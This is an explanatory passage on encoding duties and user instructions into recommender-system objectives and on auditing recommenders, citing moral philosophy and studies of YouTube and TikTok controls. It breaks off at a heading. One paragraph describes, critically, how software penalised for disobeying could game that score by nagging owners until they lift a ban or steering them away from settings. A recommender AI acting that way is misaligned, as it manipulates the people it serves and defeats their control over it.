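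Under a priority order, also called a lexicographic order, the software deals with the goals one at a time:

1. Find *v*₁, the highest value of the first goal that any slate reaches.
2. Among the slates that reach *v*₁, find *v*₂, the highest value of the second goal.
3. Continue in the same way until the goals run out or one slate is left.

On the family's television, the firm might put the child's safety first, the news rule second and the score third. While the child is watching, 24 orders have no stunt videos, and 18 of those also meet the news rule. The best-scoring of the 18 is documentary, sitcom, news, true crime. Treating safety and the news rule as constraints would give the same result.

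Constraints and a priority order give different results when duties collide. Suppose the firm must show news and protect children from footage of dangerous stunts, but the only news programme available one evening contains such footage. If both duties are constraints, no slate satisfies them, so the software cannot produce one. If the duties are ranked with child protection first, the software shows as much news as that duty allows, which that evening is none. This works only if the firm writes each duty as a goal, because the procedure halts if a stage includes a condition that nothing can meet, as *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) points out.

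The firm could also let the software recommend nothing. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulate a recommender for outings that suggests the most appealing place among those likely to be worth the journey, or nothing if there are none. Similarly, a television with no permitted programmes could show a plain grid of apps.

Priority orders can also express instructions that a weighted sum dilutes. Ceyhan built a chat interface that let staff at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway explore ways of assigning deliveries to couriers. One user repeatedly asked for the shortest possible delivery delay, but the language model translated these requests into weighted sums, in which the other goals still counted. The result matched the request only after the user asked by name for a lexicographic order, the technical term for a priority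 order. An owner who tells a television "above all, nothing frightening while my son is up" could be misunderstood in the same way, and is unlikely to know the term.

The method also works for systems that learn by trial and error. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) proved in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithms settle on behaviour that respects the order, and they used the algorithms to impose safety constraints.

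The main weakness of a priority order is that a tiny difference on a higher goal outweighs any difference on a lower one. Suppose the firm puts fit above minutes, and two documentaries have fits of 0.90 and 0.89. The software will choose the first even if the household's predicted viewing time is 10 minutes for the first and 55 for the second. Since fit is an estimate, a gap of 0.01 may be noise. Ties were common in the Twitter simulation, which had three possible answers, but they will be rare when fit is measured to two decimal places.

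The firm can create ties by ignoring small differences in fit, such as gaps below 0.05, but it has to be careful how it does so.

| Documentary | Fit | Predicted minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10 |
| B | 0.86 | 30 |
| C | 0.82 | 50 |

B beats A on minutes because their fits count as tied, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C on fit, so the comparisons form a cycle. The software can avoid this by keeping only the programmes within 0.05 of the best fit and choosing the one with the most minutes, which is B. Someone still has to choose the 0.05, which determines how much fit the firm will give up for more viewing, much as a weight would.

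The order of the goals may not be obvious either. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) applies the method to four goals. Only two had a natural order, so the researchers tried the other two in both orders. On the television, few people would dispute that the child's safety comes before news. It is much less clear whether a request for more documentaries should come before the household's enjoyment of a sitcom, and a weight may describe that choice better than a strict order.

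### Matching the method to the duty

The firm can combine methods on one screen. It can exclude what nobody in the room should see, reserve the places that a rule requires, and fill the rest by weighted sum. When the child is watching, the order is documentary, sitcom, news, true crime. When the owner is alone at eleven, it is stunt videos, documentary, news, sitcom, true crime. Instagram already combines methods this way, with the score boosts and reserved positions that Guo and colleagues describe.

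| Duty or request | Suitable method | Example on the television | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference or public value that is a matter of degree | Weighted sum with capped minutes | "More documentaries" | The weight's effect changes when the scales or predictions change |
| Preventing serious harm to a particular person | Exclusion before scoring | No dangerous stunts while the child may be watching | The software must recognise both the stunt and the child |
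| A guaranteed place for certain content | Constraint on every slate | News among the first three items | There may be nothing suitable to show |
| A target across many households | Constraint with a regularly recalculated price | A set share of recommendations for local producers | Some households may get none |
| Preventing harm from repetition | Constraint on a running count | A weekly limit on bleak programmes | Somebody has to choose the limit |
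| Duties that can collide | Priority order | The child's safety before the news rule | A tiny difference on the higher goal can decide everything |

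## Whether one number can express a duty

Exclusions, reserved places and weights look like three different tools, but on the family's television one number per slate can do the work of all of them. Suppose the child is watching and the software counts at most 60 predicted minutes for any programme. A slate's score, the total for its first three programmes at *w* = 1, then lies between 0 and 6, and the firm can use

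*N* = 14 × *safe* + 7 × *news* + *score*

Here *safe* is 1 if the slate has no stunt videos and 0 if it has any, and *news* is 1 if public-service news is among the first three items and 0 otherwise.

| First three programmes | *safe* | *news* | *score* | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary, sitcom, news | 1 | 1 | 3.1 | 24.1 |
| Documentary, sitcom, true crime | 1 | 0 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Stunts, documentary, news | 0 | 1 | 3.8 | 10.8 |
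| Stunts, documentary, sitcom | 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

No score can make up for missing news, because 7 is more than 6. News and the score together can't make up for a stunt video, because 14 is more than 13.

### Which orderings have numbers

A single number per slate can represent any complete and consistent ordering of a finite set of slates. An ordering is complete if, for any two slates, one is better or they tie. It is consistent if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Each slate's number can be the count of slates it is at least as good as, including itself. Five programmes can be ordered in 120 ways, so if there are no ties, the best slate gets 120 and the worst gets 1.

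The firm can put anything first in the ordering, including a duty. It can give the highest number even to the mixed slate of documentaries and news, which no pair of weights would rank first. But no numbers fit the three documentaries whose comparisons formed a cycle, because each would need a higher number than the next, and the last would need a higher number than the first.

A single number can't express every ordering of an infinite set. In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a priority order over two continuous quantities has no numerical representation. Suppose fit comes first and minutes second, and both can take any value on a continuous scale. If two programmes have a fit of 0.5, one with 10 predicted minutes and the other with 20, the 20-minute programme must have a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Every other value of fit has its own gap, and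 no two gaps overlap, because every programme with a higher fit must have a higher number than every programme with a lower fit. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as values of fit. But all the fractions can be listed one after another, while a continuous scale has too many points to list, so no such set of numbers can exist.

Shi, Wang and Zhang show in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* that a priority order has a numerical representation if and only if at most one goal has too many levels to list, and that goal comes last. A yes-or-no duty ranked above viewing time *m*, measured continuously in minutes, meets this condition. One formula is *duty* + *m*/(1 + *m*), where *duty* is 1 if the duty is met and 0 if it is not. The fraction never reaches 1, so no amount of viewing can outweigh the duty.

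Debreu's problem doesn't arise on a real television, because its catalogue is finite and its software stores every estimate to a limited number of digits. But rounding can erase the differences between slates, because a common number format in machine learning keeps only about seven significant digits. If an engineer gives safety a weight of 100 million to make sure it dominates, adding a score of 3.1 or 3.4 leaves the total unchanged, so safe slates with those scores tie.

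### Rewriting a duty as a value

Moral philosophers disagree about whether a number like *N* expresses a duty or only imitates one. Consequentialists hold that an act is right when no alternative has a better outcome. Consequentialising a duty means rewriting it as a value that people should maximise. *Consequentialize This* (Campbell Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's instruction to take the features of an act that matter and "build them into the consequences". If breaking a promise is wrong, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome. If breaking it is wrong no matter how much good it would do, the broken promise gets a negative weight that takes priority over everything else. The formula for *N* treats the firm's two duties this way.

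Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that consequentializing works for any plausible moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical version, which ranks the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids.

Campbell Brown thinks the method has limits. He proves that a theory amounts to maximising one fixed, complete ranking of outcomes if and only if it meets three conditions:

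- Whether an outcome is right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- At least one available option is always right.
- If one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong one never becomes right while the other is still available.

The last condition is the least obvious, and an ordinary duty of care can violate it. Such a duty requires reasonable steps, not necessarily the best possible ones. Suppose "reasonable" means recommending a programme with at least 80% of the best available fit. On Monday the available programmes have fits of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.62, so the cut-off is 0.72 and the firm may recommend either of the top two. On Tuesday the programme with a fit of 0.90 is no longer in the catalogue, so the cut-off drops to 0.60 and the firm may recommend either of the remaining two. A fixed score can't represent this duty, because it would have to rank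 the 0.75 programme above the 0.62 one on Monday and equal to it on Tuesday.

The software can solve this by recalculating its scores from whatever is available that evening. Brown objects that there is then no single good that everybody should maximise. This is a serious objection to consequentialism as a theory, but the firm only needs the software to choose the right slate. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further and argues that even standard Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics can't be rewritten as consequentialist theories.

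### An instruction that has to last

A score that depends only on the programmes shown can't establish whether the firm did its duty, because the screen can look the same whether or not the firm followed the owner's instruction. Suppose the owner banned true crime in March and none appears in October. The firm may still be following the ban, or it may have dropped the ban in April and be showing no true crime only because the household's predicted viewing time for it is low.

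Consequentialists can reply that an outcome includes more than the programmes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they now usually count everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, including whether it kept a promise. The firm would then score whole histories of settings and slates. Thirty evenings with 120 possible orders each make about 2 × 10⁶² histories. The scores exist because that number is finite, but there are too many to write out, so the firm would need a formula.

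Even a full history doesn't show what the ranking software would have done in other circumstances. A lasting instruction not to show true crime would have kept it off the screen if a popular new series had come out in June, whether or not one did. To capture this, the firm has to score the software by what it would do on many possible evenings.

Treating obedience as a quantity also creates a bad incentive. If the software loses a point for each instruction it breaks, it can get a perfect score by obeying the owner, but also by asking "are you sure?" every night until the owner lifts the ban, or by steering owners away from the settings menu so that they never give an instruction. The firm could add a penalty for each of these tricks, but it would have to think of them all. Storing the instruction where the objective can't affect it, as Instagram does with people's edits, is much simpler.

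### One child or two

Recommenders sometimes show people unfamiliar items to learn how they respond. Suppose that showing a dangerous stunt video to one child would teach the software to recognise such videos and so keep them from two other children. If the objective subtracts 14 for each child who sees one, showing the video subtracts 14 but avoids subtracting 28, so it gives the higher score. Raising the penalty doesn't change this, because both amounts increase in the same proportion.

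The philosopher Robert Nozick called this kind of objective a "utilitarianism of rights". He thought rights instead limit what anyone may do to a person, even when crossing the limit would reduce the total number of violations. A directed duty has the same structure, since the firm owes it to this child. TikTok reportedly withheld a safeguard from about a tenth of its users in a test, which raises the same issue on a much larger scale.

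Consequentialists usually respond by letting the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, it would be wrong for Abe to break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his. This breaks Campbell Brown's condition that the ranking must not depend on who is choosing, but that isn't a problem for a firm, because its objective only has to guide its own choices. The objective would count only the wrongs the firm itself commits.

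However, the firm itself may be the one that would otherwise wrong the two other children next month. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that theories of this kind also forbid telling one lie now to avoid telling five equally bad ones later. To match them, the objective must count only the wrongs done in the current decision. A recommender that scores each evening's slate separately already does this, but one that learns to maximise a total over a whole year will wrong one child now to avoid wronging two later. A firm may have good reasons for a long-term objective, such as keeping households satisfied, but it should take duties to individual children out of the total before adopting one.

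### Goods that resist comparison

An evening of documentaries and an evening of election coverage may be good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they might not be equally good either. If they were exactly equal, replacing one documentary with a slightly better one would make the documentary evening better than the election evening. If that seems wrong, the evenings are incomparable, and no numbers can represent how good they are, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

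A firm can still avoid bad choices by showing any slate as long as no other slate is better. Brown defends this standard with the example of a promise to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain. Showing the visitor Salisbury Cathedral keeps the promise if nothing is more impressive, even if the cathedral and Stonehenge are incomparable.

A fixed score can't always reproduce the standard. For example, there may be no way to compare a benefit to the parent with a benefit to the child.

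| Slate | Benefit to the parent | Benefit to the child |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

When all three slates are available, B is acceptable, but C is a mistake because A is better for the parent and no worse for the child. If A is unavailable, B and C are both acceptable. B would therefore have to score higher than C in the first case and the same as C in the second. Brown uses these numbers to show that such a theory breaks his third condition.

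A television has to show something, though, and accepting any unbeaten slate is risky. The software might replace the improved documentary evening with the news evening, and later replace that with the original documentary evening. Neither change is a mistake by itself, but the household ends up with a worse slate than the one it started with. Scoring slates with a single number prevents this, so a number is a useful way to choose consistently between incomparable goods, as long as the firm doesn't claim to have discovered that documentaries are worth 1.2 times as much as news. The firm could also leave that choice to the owner.

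### Duties when harm is only probable

Suppose the firm has an absolute duty not to show a child a video that leads to an injury. It can't know in advance which videos will, so it needs a rule about probabilities. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three kinds of rule: forbid every risk, forbid only certain harm, or forbid risks above a threshold.

| Rule | One video with a 1.1% risk | A hundred videos with a 0.9% risk each | One video with a one-in-a-billion risk |
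|---|---|---|---|
| No risk at all | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No certain harm | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| At most 1% per video | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| At most 1% for everything a child sees | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

If a recommender had to avoid every risk of injury to a child, it could show nothing, because a child could trip while running to see even a documentary. A rule against only certain harm would be useless, because harm is almost never certain. A limit on the risk of each video, such as 1%, doesn't limit the total risk from watching many. If a child watches a hundred videos that each carry an independent 0.9% risk of injury, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 59.5%. The rule allows this but forbids a single video with a 1.1% risk.

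*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises this problem with an example. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. Shooting a deliberate killer is right, but shooting someone who is unaware of the danger is absolutely forbidden. If the chance that each skier is unaware is just below the threshold above which shooting is wrong, it is right to shoot each one, considered alone. Yet the chance that at least one is unaware is above the threshold, so it seems wrong to shoot both.

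Applying the threshold to everything a child sees solves the hundred-video case, but each video can then carry a risk of only about 0.01%. It also leaves open why the total should cover only one child. Huemer points out that a court system with very high standards of proof will still punish some innocent people over millions of trials. Likewise, if an evening's television carries a one-in-ten-million risk of injury and 100 million households watch, the chance of at least one injury is 99.995%, and a firm required to keep that chance below 1% would have to stop showing anything.

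One reply is to limit the risk to each person instead of the risk that somebody gets hurt. Huemer objects with the example of a soldier who can end a war in several ways. A 10% limit would forbid the soldier to shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, but would allow the soldier to destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million civilians, because each resident's risk is only 10%. A recommender's randomised experiment could raise the same problem. If it showed a random 0.5% of a million children a video certain to injure any child who sees it, it would meet a limit of 1% per child and injure 5,000 of them. A limit per child is worth having, but the firm also needs to limit the expected number of injuries.

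Tarsney suggests judging each choice separately, so that two acceptable risks never add up to an unacceptable one. He admits the awkward result that someone who could kill both skiers with one bullet may do so only if they could also have shot each skier separately. The result is worse for recommenders, because some build a slate one item at a time, which looks like a hundred choices, and others score whole slates, which looks like one. The child's risk is 59.5% in both cases, so the firm's duty shouldn't depend on how its engineers wrote the software.

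In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) tries to make absolute priorities workable. He explains that an infinite penalty for a death fails because any chance of an infinite loss is itself an infinite loss. A medicine with a 20% chance of killing the patient would be no worse than one with a chance of one in 100 million. He instead gives each outcome two numbers, one for deaths and one for lesser harms such as headaches, and compares the lesser harms only when the first numbers tie. This ranks the medicines correctly, but any tiny risk of death still outweighs any number of headaches. Building on Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), he therefore allows people to ignore risks below a very low threshold.

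Whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose people may ignore risks below one in five million, and ten pills in a pile of ten million are poisoned. Someone who takes a pill at random has a one in a million chance of picking a poisoned one, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is one in ten million, so someone who considers the ten pills separately can ignore them all. A firm could likewise ignore the risk from dangerous videos by assessing each one separately.

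Smith's solution is to ignore a risk when the outcome would be abnormal enough, meaning that it would need a special explanation. An injury during a cookery programme would need one, but a child getting hurt copying a stunt would not, however finely the firm divides its catalogue. This test fits the duty to the child well, but it is demanding when the software picks videos at random. Even if only one video in ten million is dangerous, picking it would need no special explanation, so the firm couldn't ignore that risk.

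Huemer would give up absolute priority. If a certain injury has a finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of injury has weight *p* × *W*. The hundred videos then amount to 0.9 expected injuries and the single video to 0.011, which puts them in a sensible order. But *W* is hard to choose. Suppose an injury counts as much as 10,000 minutes of viewing. A 0.9% risk then counts as much as 90 minutes, so the software won't recommend a stunt video that the household would watch for 60. But the software would also accept a certain injury to one child if 167 households each watched for an extra hour. Raising *W* to a billion minutes still allows such a trade, because 100 million households could each watch for ten more minutes. It also makes a one-in-a-million risk count as much as 1,000 minutes, so the software could recommend very little.

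Finite weights are still the best of these options if the firm limits what it weighs against the risk. A flood warning might justify some risk to a child, and so might the child's own enjoyment of an ordinary programme. Viewing time in other people's homes shouldn't count, since it mostly measures the firm's income.

### The right order and the right reason

One television might be designed to hide stunt videos from a child because they are dangerous, and another because advertisers don't want to appear next to them. The family would see the same screen on both until a helmet company decided to sponsor stunt videos. Then only the television designed to hide dangerous videos would still protect the child.

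Dreier thinks that two moral theories that agree about every possible act are one theory in two notations, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Others think the reason an act is wrong still matters. Christopher Howard, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, says that the reason not to kill one person to save five lies in the value of that person, but that a consequentialist has to locate it in the killer's wish for clean hands. The encyclopedia's reply is that respect for the person could explain the wish. Other philosophers rewrite duties as values only so they can calculate with probabilities, and accept that the result may hide why an act is wrong. A firm that writes a ranking objective is in much the same position as these philosophers.

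If two objectives produce the same ranking in every possible case, the different reasons behind them will never affect what appears on the screen. But a firm can check only some cases. A penalty of 1.3 on stunt videos gave the same order as excluding them, but only until their predicted minutes doubled. Knowing the reason behind a rule therefore helps predict what the software will do in untested cases.

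The reason also matters after something goes wrong. If an objective treats an injury as a low score, better evenings later can offset it, but the firm still owes the injured child an apology and probably compensation. The reason matters when staff change the formula too, because an engineer who finds the number 14 in the code and doesn't know it is there to protect a child may lower it to make room for a new goal.

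## Auditing the system

The family can't look up the number 14 in the code, as an engineer at the firm can, and even with the full formula they couldn't work out what reaches their screen. A recommender audit tests what a recommender shows. The family's television needs two audits.

An auditor uses a request test to find out whether a stated preference changes what the television recommends. If true crime falls from 20% to 10% of recommendations after the owner asks for less of it, the request may have caused the drop, but so may the end of a popular true crime series that week. The auditor therefore needs to compare two sets of screens for which only the request differs.

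In a duty test, the auditor compares screens with a standard to find out whether the firm keeps its duties. One stunt video shown to the child proves a breach, but proving there are none is much harder. If the true rate of breaches is *p*, the chance of finding none on *n* independent screens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So 3,000 clean screens rule out only rates above one in 1,000. At that rate, if 100 million households each turned on the television once, 100,000 would get a breach.

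Auditors have four main methods for both tests.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can't show about requests | What it can't show about duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised test inside the firm | The live system, its logs and the power to assign users to groups | Whether a measure the firm didn't choose would give the same answer | What happens without a safeguard that the firm can't decently withhold |
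| Test accounts | Ordinary accounts and software to run them | How much an ordinary person's occasional button press achieves | Whether anybody came to harm |
| Data donated by users | Volunteers who install a tool or hand over their records | What happens to people who don't volunteer, or on devices the tool can't reach | What young children see, unless their parents volunteer them |
| Independent audit required by law | The firm's data, documents and staff | Anything the auditor decides not to test | Whether the firm's own definition of the duty is the right one |

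### Tests inside the firm

A firm can run the best request test because it can randomly give millions of people either a working control or a partly disabled one. Meta did this with Instagram's list of interests. But the firm also chooses the measure. Guo and colleagues counted a new interest as served if one matching video arrived the same day, so somebody who asked for painting and got one painting video among 200 would count as a success. An outsider might have measured the share of the feed that matched the interest. The firm could remove most of this problem by agreeing on the measure with an outsider before the experiment starts.

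Randomised tests of whether the firm meets its duties are awkward because the obvious control group is people without the safeguard, as in TikTok's reported test on a tenth of its users. The firm can avoid withholding the safeguard by comparing its present version with a stricter one.

A firm can also study its existing logs without changing the system. Park compared 698 news readers' stated interests with their clicks and found a partial match, then examined what the app had recommended. Of 11,440 clicks on days when the reader had a logged list of recommendations, 11.29% were on articles in that day's list. If each list had been a random selection from everything the app recommended to anybody that day, the figure would have been 9.13%, so the lists were only weakly related to what people read. Most clicks came through headline sections, so an auditor who examined only the recommended list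 would miss how people reached most of the articles they clicked.

The logs have gaps too. They record the lists the software generated, but not whether anyone saw them or whether a list came before or after the click.

Park's audit also shows how easily a comparison can mislead. Recommendations looked far more varied than clicks, with an average gap of 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five clicks can't cover as many categories as a hundred recommendations. The gap shrank to 0.032 when Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks among readers with at least five clicks. Clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations on another measure, of how far a few categories dominated.

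Park doesn't compare stated interests directly with recommendations, which is the comparison a television owner would care about most. Even that comparison wouldn't be a full request test, since people who list sport probably also click on sport, and the app could be responding to the clicks. To separate the effect of stated interests from that of clicks, the firm would have to change some people's stated interests at random, or at least randomly choose whose stated interests the software uses.

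### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Outsiders can't assign YouTube's users to groups, but Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, did this with volunteers who used its browser extension. The extension, described in Ricks and McCrosky's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), randomly assigned each volunteer to a group and put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube's videos. When a volunteer pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or nothing if the volunteer was in the control group.

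Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 22,722 volunteers received almost 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022, and that 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. Research assistants then judged 44,434 pairs, each made up of a rejected video and a later recommendation. They called the recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The study's summary page, *Does this button work?*, gives the share of bad recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented.

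| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

These reductions are relative to the control group, where Mozilla's software classed about 2.3% of recommendations as bad. If the best button worked equally well across all recommendations, it would cut that share to about 1.3%. The assistants' own figures don't measure how common bad recommendations are, because Mozilla mostly gave them pairs chosen to cover a wide range of predicted similarity.

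The result also depends on what a button is supposed to do. YouTube replied that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, according to Gizmodo. By that standard, pressing "not interested" on one horror clip needn't stop YouTube from recommending another. Mozilla itself accepts that a single press may not justify suppressing a topic for good.

"Don't recommend channel" can be tested more fairly because its intended effect is clearer. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* found that the rejected channel supplied about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% in the group whose button sent this instruction. That is a reduction of three-quarters, but the button's name implies that the channel should no longer be recommended at all. Some people may have searched for the channel and watched it again. Mozilla couldn't rule this out from its data, but thought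 it unlikely to explain every case.

The study also tested whether people would give more feedback if it were easier. Among volunteers who gave 50 pieces of feedback or fewer, those with the extra button gave 50 per 1,000 videos watched and those without it gave 23. When a firm defends a weak control by pointing out that few people use it, the firm's own menu design may be the reason for the low use.

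This method's main strength is that real volunteers rejected videos they didn't want. But people who install a tool to investigate YouTube are probably more dissatisfied than most users, and a browser extension can't observe what happens in a phone app or on a television.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Auditors can use test accounts without recruiting volunteers. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran such accounts on simulated phones to test TikTok's controls. To give the accounts identical histories, they recorded the messages that one account's app sent to TikTok as it watched videos, then sent the same messages from new accounts. TikTok's software treated each new account as if it had watched those videos.

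The researchers trained each account on one topic by watching every video about it and skipping the rest. After 200 videos, cooking made up 44.5% of the feed for the cooking account, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. In a first experiment, they made six clones of a cooking account and used a different behaviour for each pair over the next 200 videos.

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
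|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button reduced cooking content to roughly the level of an untrained account. In ten of fifteen further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, it reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. There was no significant difference in the other five.

They then had half the accounts change their behaviour. When accounts that had been skipping a topic began to watch it again, the topic returned in 11 of the 15 runs, meaning they received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. When accounts that had been pressing "Not Interested" stopped pressing but went on watching, the topic returned in 5 of the 15.

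The cooking experiment helps to interpret the European Commission's complaint that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than explicit requests. The button outweighed viewing while the accounts kept pressing it, but in a third of the later runs, viewing outweighed the button once they stopped. An owner who expects one instruction to last would have reason to complain, although a test done while the accounts were still pressing the button would have given TikTok a good result.

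TikTok's button cut cooking videos by 84% here, whereas YouTube's "not interested" button prevented 11% of bad recommendations in Mozilla's study. The platforms, years and measures differ, but much of the gap probably arises because the test accounts pressed the button on every cooking video they recognised, or about 48 times per 1,000 videos. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each over the whole study. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), which examined about 7,600 users of a video service, found that 60% had reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw.

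The TikTok accounts also never showed interest in anything else. A person who is tired of cooking videos may start watching cat videos, and Li and colleagues found that people deliberately search, click and skip to steer their feeds. Testing a single button doesn't capture these behaviors. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that a control can have a statistically significant effect and still fall short of what people expect from it.

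Newer audits try to make test accounts more lifelike. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), each test runs for 15 days. Software predicts how a particular kind of user would respond to each video, and after a second or two the account skips any that wouldn't interest that user. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) ran YouTube accounts from machines in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as their preferred language, and recorded the homepage, search results, sidebar and autoplayed videos. Covering all four is wise because Mozilla found that YouTube's controls worked slightly better on the homepage than in the sidebar.

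### How many accounts a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the setting "less true crime" cuts true crime from 20% of the television's recommendations to 10%. The auditor creates accounts with the same viewing history, randomly chooses half of them, switches the setting on for those and compares the two groups. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. The number of independent recommendations needed in each group is

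*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)]² / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 199

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The value 0.15 is the average of the two shares.

Four accounts with 50 recommendations each aren't enough, because recommendations to the same account aren't independent. If the software classifies an account as a true crime fan, all 50 of its recommendations will reflect that. With *m* recommendations per account and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. For *m* = 50 and *ρ* = 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9, so each group needs about 1,174 recommendations, or 24 accounts.

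| Recommendations per account | Accounts per group, if *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 199 |
| 50 | 24 |
| 500 | 21 |

Collecting ten times as many recommendations from each account reduces the number of accounts needed per group by only three. If the correlation were 0.01, six accounts with 50 recommendations each would be enough, so a small pilot to estimate the correlation is worth running.

Labelling mistakes also increase the number of accounts an audit needs. Kaplan and colleagues had a language model decide which videos were about cooking, and it missed about a fifth of them. If the television's auditor missed a fifth of the true crime, the two shares would appear to be 16% and 8%, and each group would need 31 accounts instead of 24.

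The TikTok study compared two accounts of each kind in most of its tests and treated their 400 videos as independent. If the correlation between videos shown to the same account were 0.1, those 400 videos would be about as informative as 19 independent ones, and the difference between 16% and 4.75% could easily be due to chance. The true correlation is probably lower, because four clones in a preliminary check received similar amounts of cooking. The repeated runs are still better evidence than the significance of any one comparison.

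### Comparing feeds to test a duty

Auditors can check whether a firm meets its duty to children by comparing test accounts that differ in the user's age. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) used accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. The researchers scrolled passively on some accounts and searched first on others. They chose the least restrictive parental settings when sign-up asked for them, so they tested the weakest protection a parent could select.

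If the younger and older accounts receive the same number of harmful videos, the platform's age protection has little effect. Even if the younger account receives fewer, the number may be too high, so an auditor needs a standard for that account as well as a comparison with the older one. On the family's television, the account holder is an adult, so the auditor would have to vary whether the child is watching instead of the age on the account.

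*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes that an auditor check whether a platform's ranking takes people too far from a baseline feed of content they have agreed to see. On a social network, this baseline could be a random selection of posts from accounts they follow. The procedure doesn't require anyone to list harmful content.

1. The auditor invents a user, including a history and the accounts that the user follows.
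2. The platform runs its ranking for that user and returns a feed of *m* items, along with a baseline feed of the same length.
3. The auditor shuffles the two feeds, so as not to know which is which, and fits the same statistical model to each.
4. If the two fitted models differ by more than a set threshold, the platform fails. If not, the auditor repeats the test with the next invented user, and the platform passes only if it gets through all of them.

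In the simplest version, the model has one parameter, the share of items on some topic. If the shares in the two feeds are *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, and the auditor tests one invented user with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the platform fails when

(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)² / (*θ*(1 − *θ*)) > 2 × 3.84 / *m*

for *θ* equal to either share. Suppose true crime is 20% of the ranked feed and 10% of the baseline. The left side is then 0.111 for the baseline share and 0.063 for the other. With 50 items in each feed, the threshold is 0.154 and the platform passes, although it has doubled the amount of true crime. With 100 items, the threshold is 0.077 and it fails.

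When a feed is short, the audit therefore resolves doubt in the platform's favor. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) develops a related test that follows feeds over time and limits the chance of wrongly clearing a platform as well as wrongly faulting it, which is fairer to the public.

An earlier paper by Cen and Shah, *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020), compares feeds under different inputs, such as two invented users who differ in only one respect. The feeds should match if, for instance, the users differ only in health information that the law forbids the firm to use, but they should differ if one user has asked for less true crime or has a child in the room. A test with too small a sample will usually find no difference, so the firm will usually pass if the feeds should match and fail if they should differ. The auditor therefore has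 to decide which result counts as a pass before choosing the sample size.

These procedures require the firm only to run its ranking on the auditor's invented users, not to reveal its code or any real person's data. A dishonest firm could run a more compliant version for the auditor than for the public, so it would be sensible to compare the results with those from a few ordinary test accounts that the firm doesn't know about.

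The baseline also limits what the test can catch. Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys conspiracy theories. That person's baseline feed will contain them, so a platform that recommends them can pass. The paper therefore recommends using the test alongside other rules. On the family's television, the owner's baseline would include stunt videos because the owner likes them, so the firm could pass while showing those videos to the child.

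### Audits required by law

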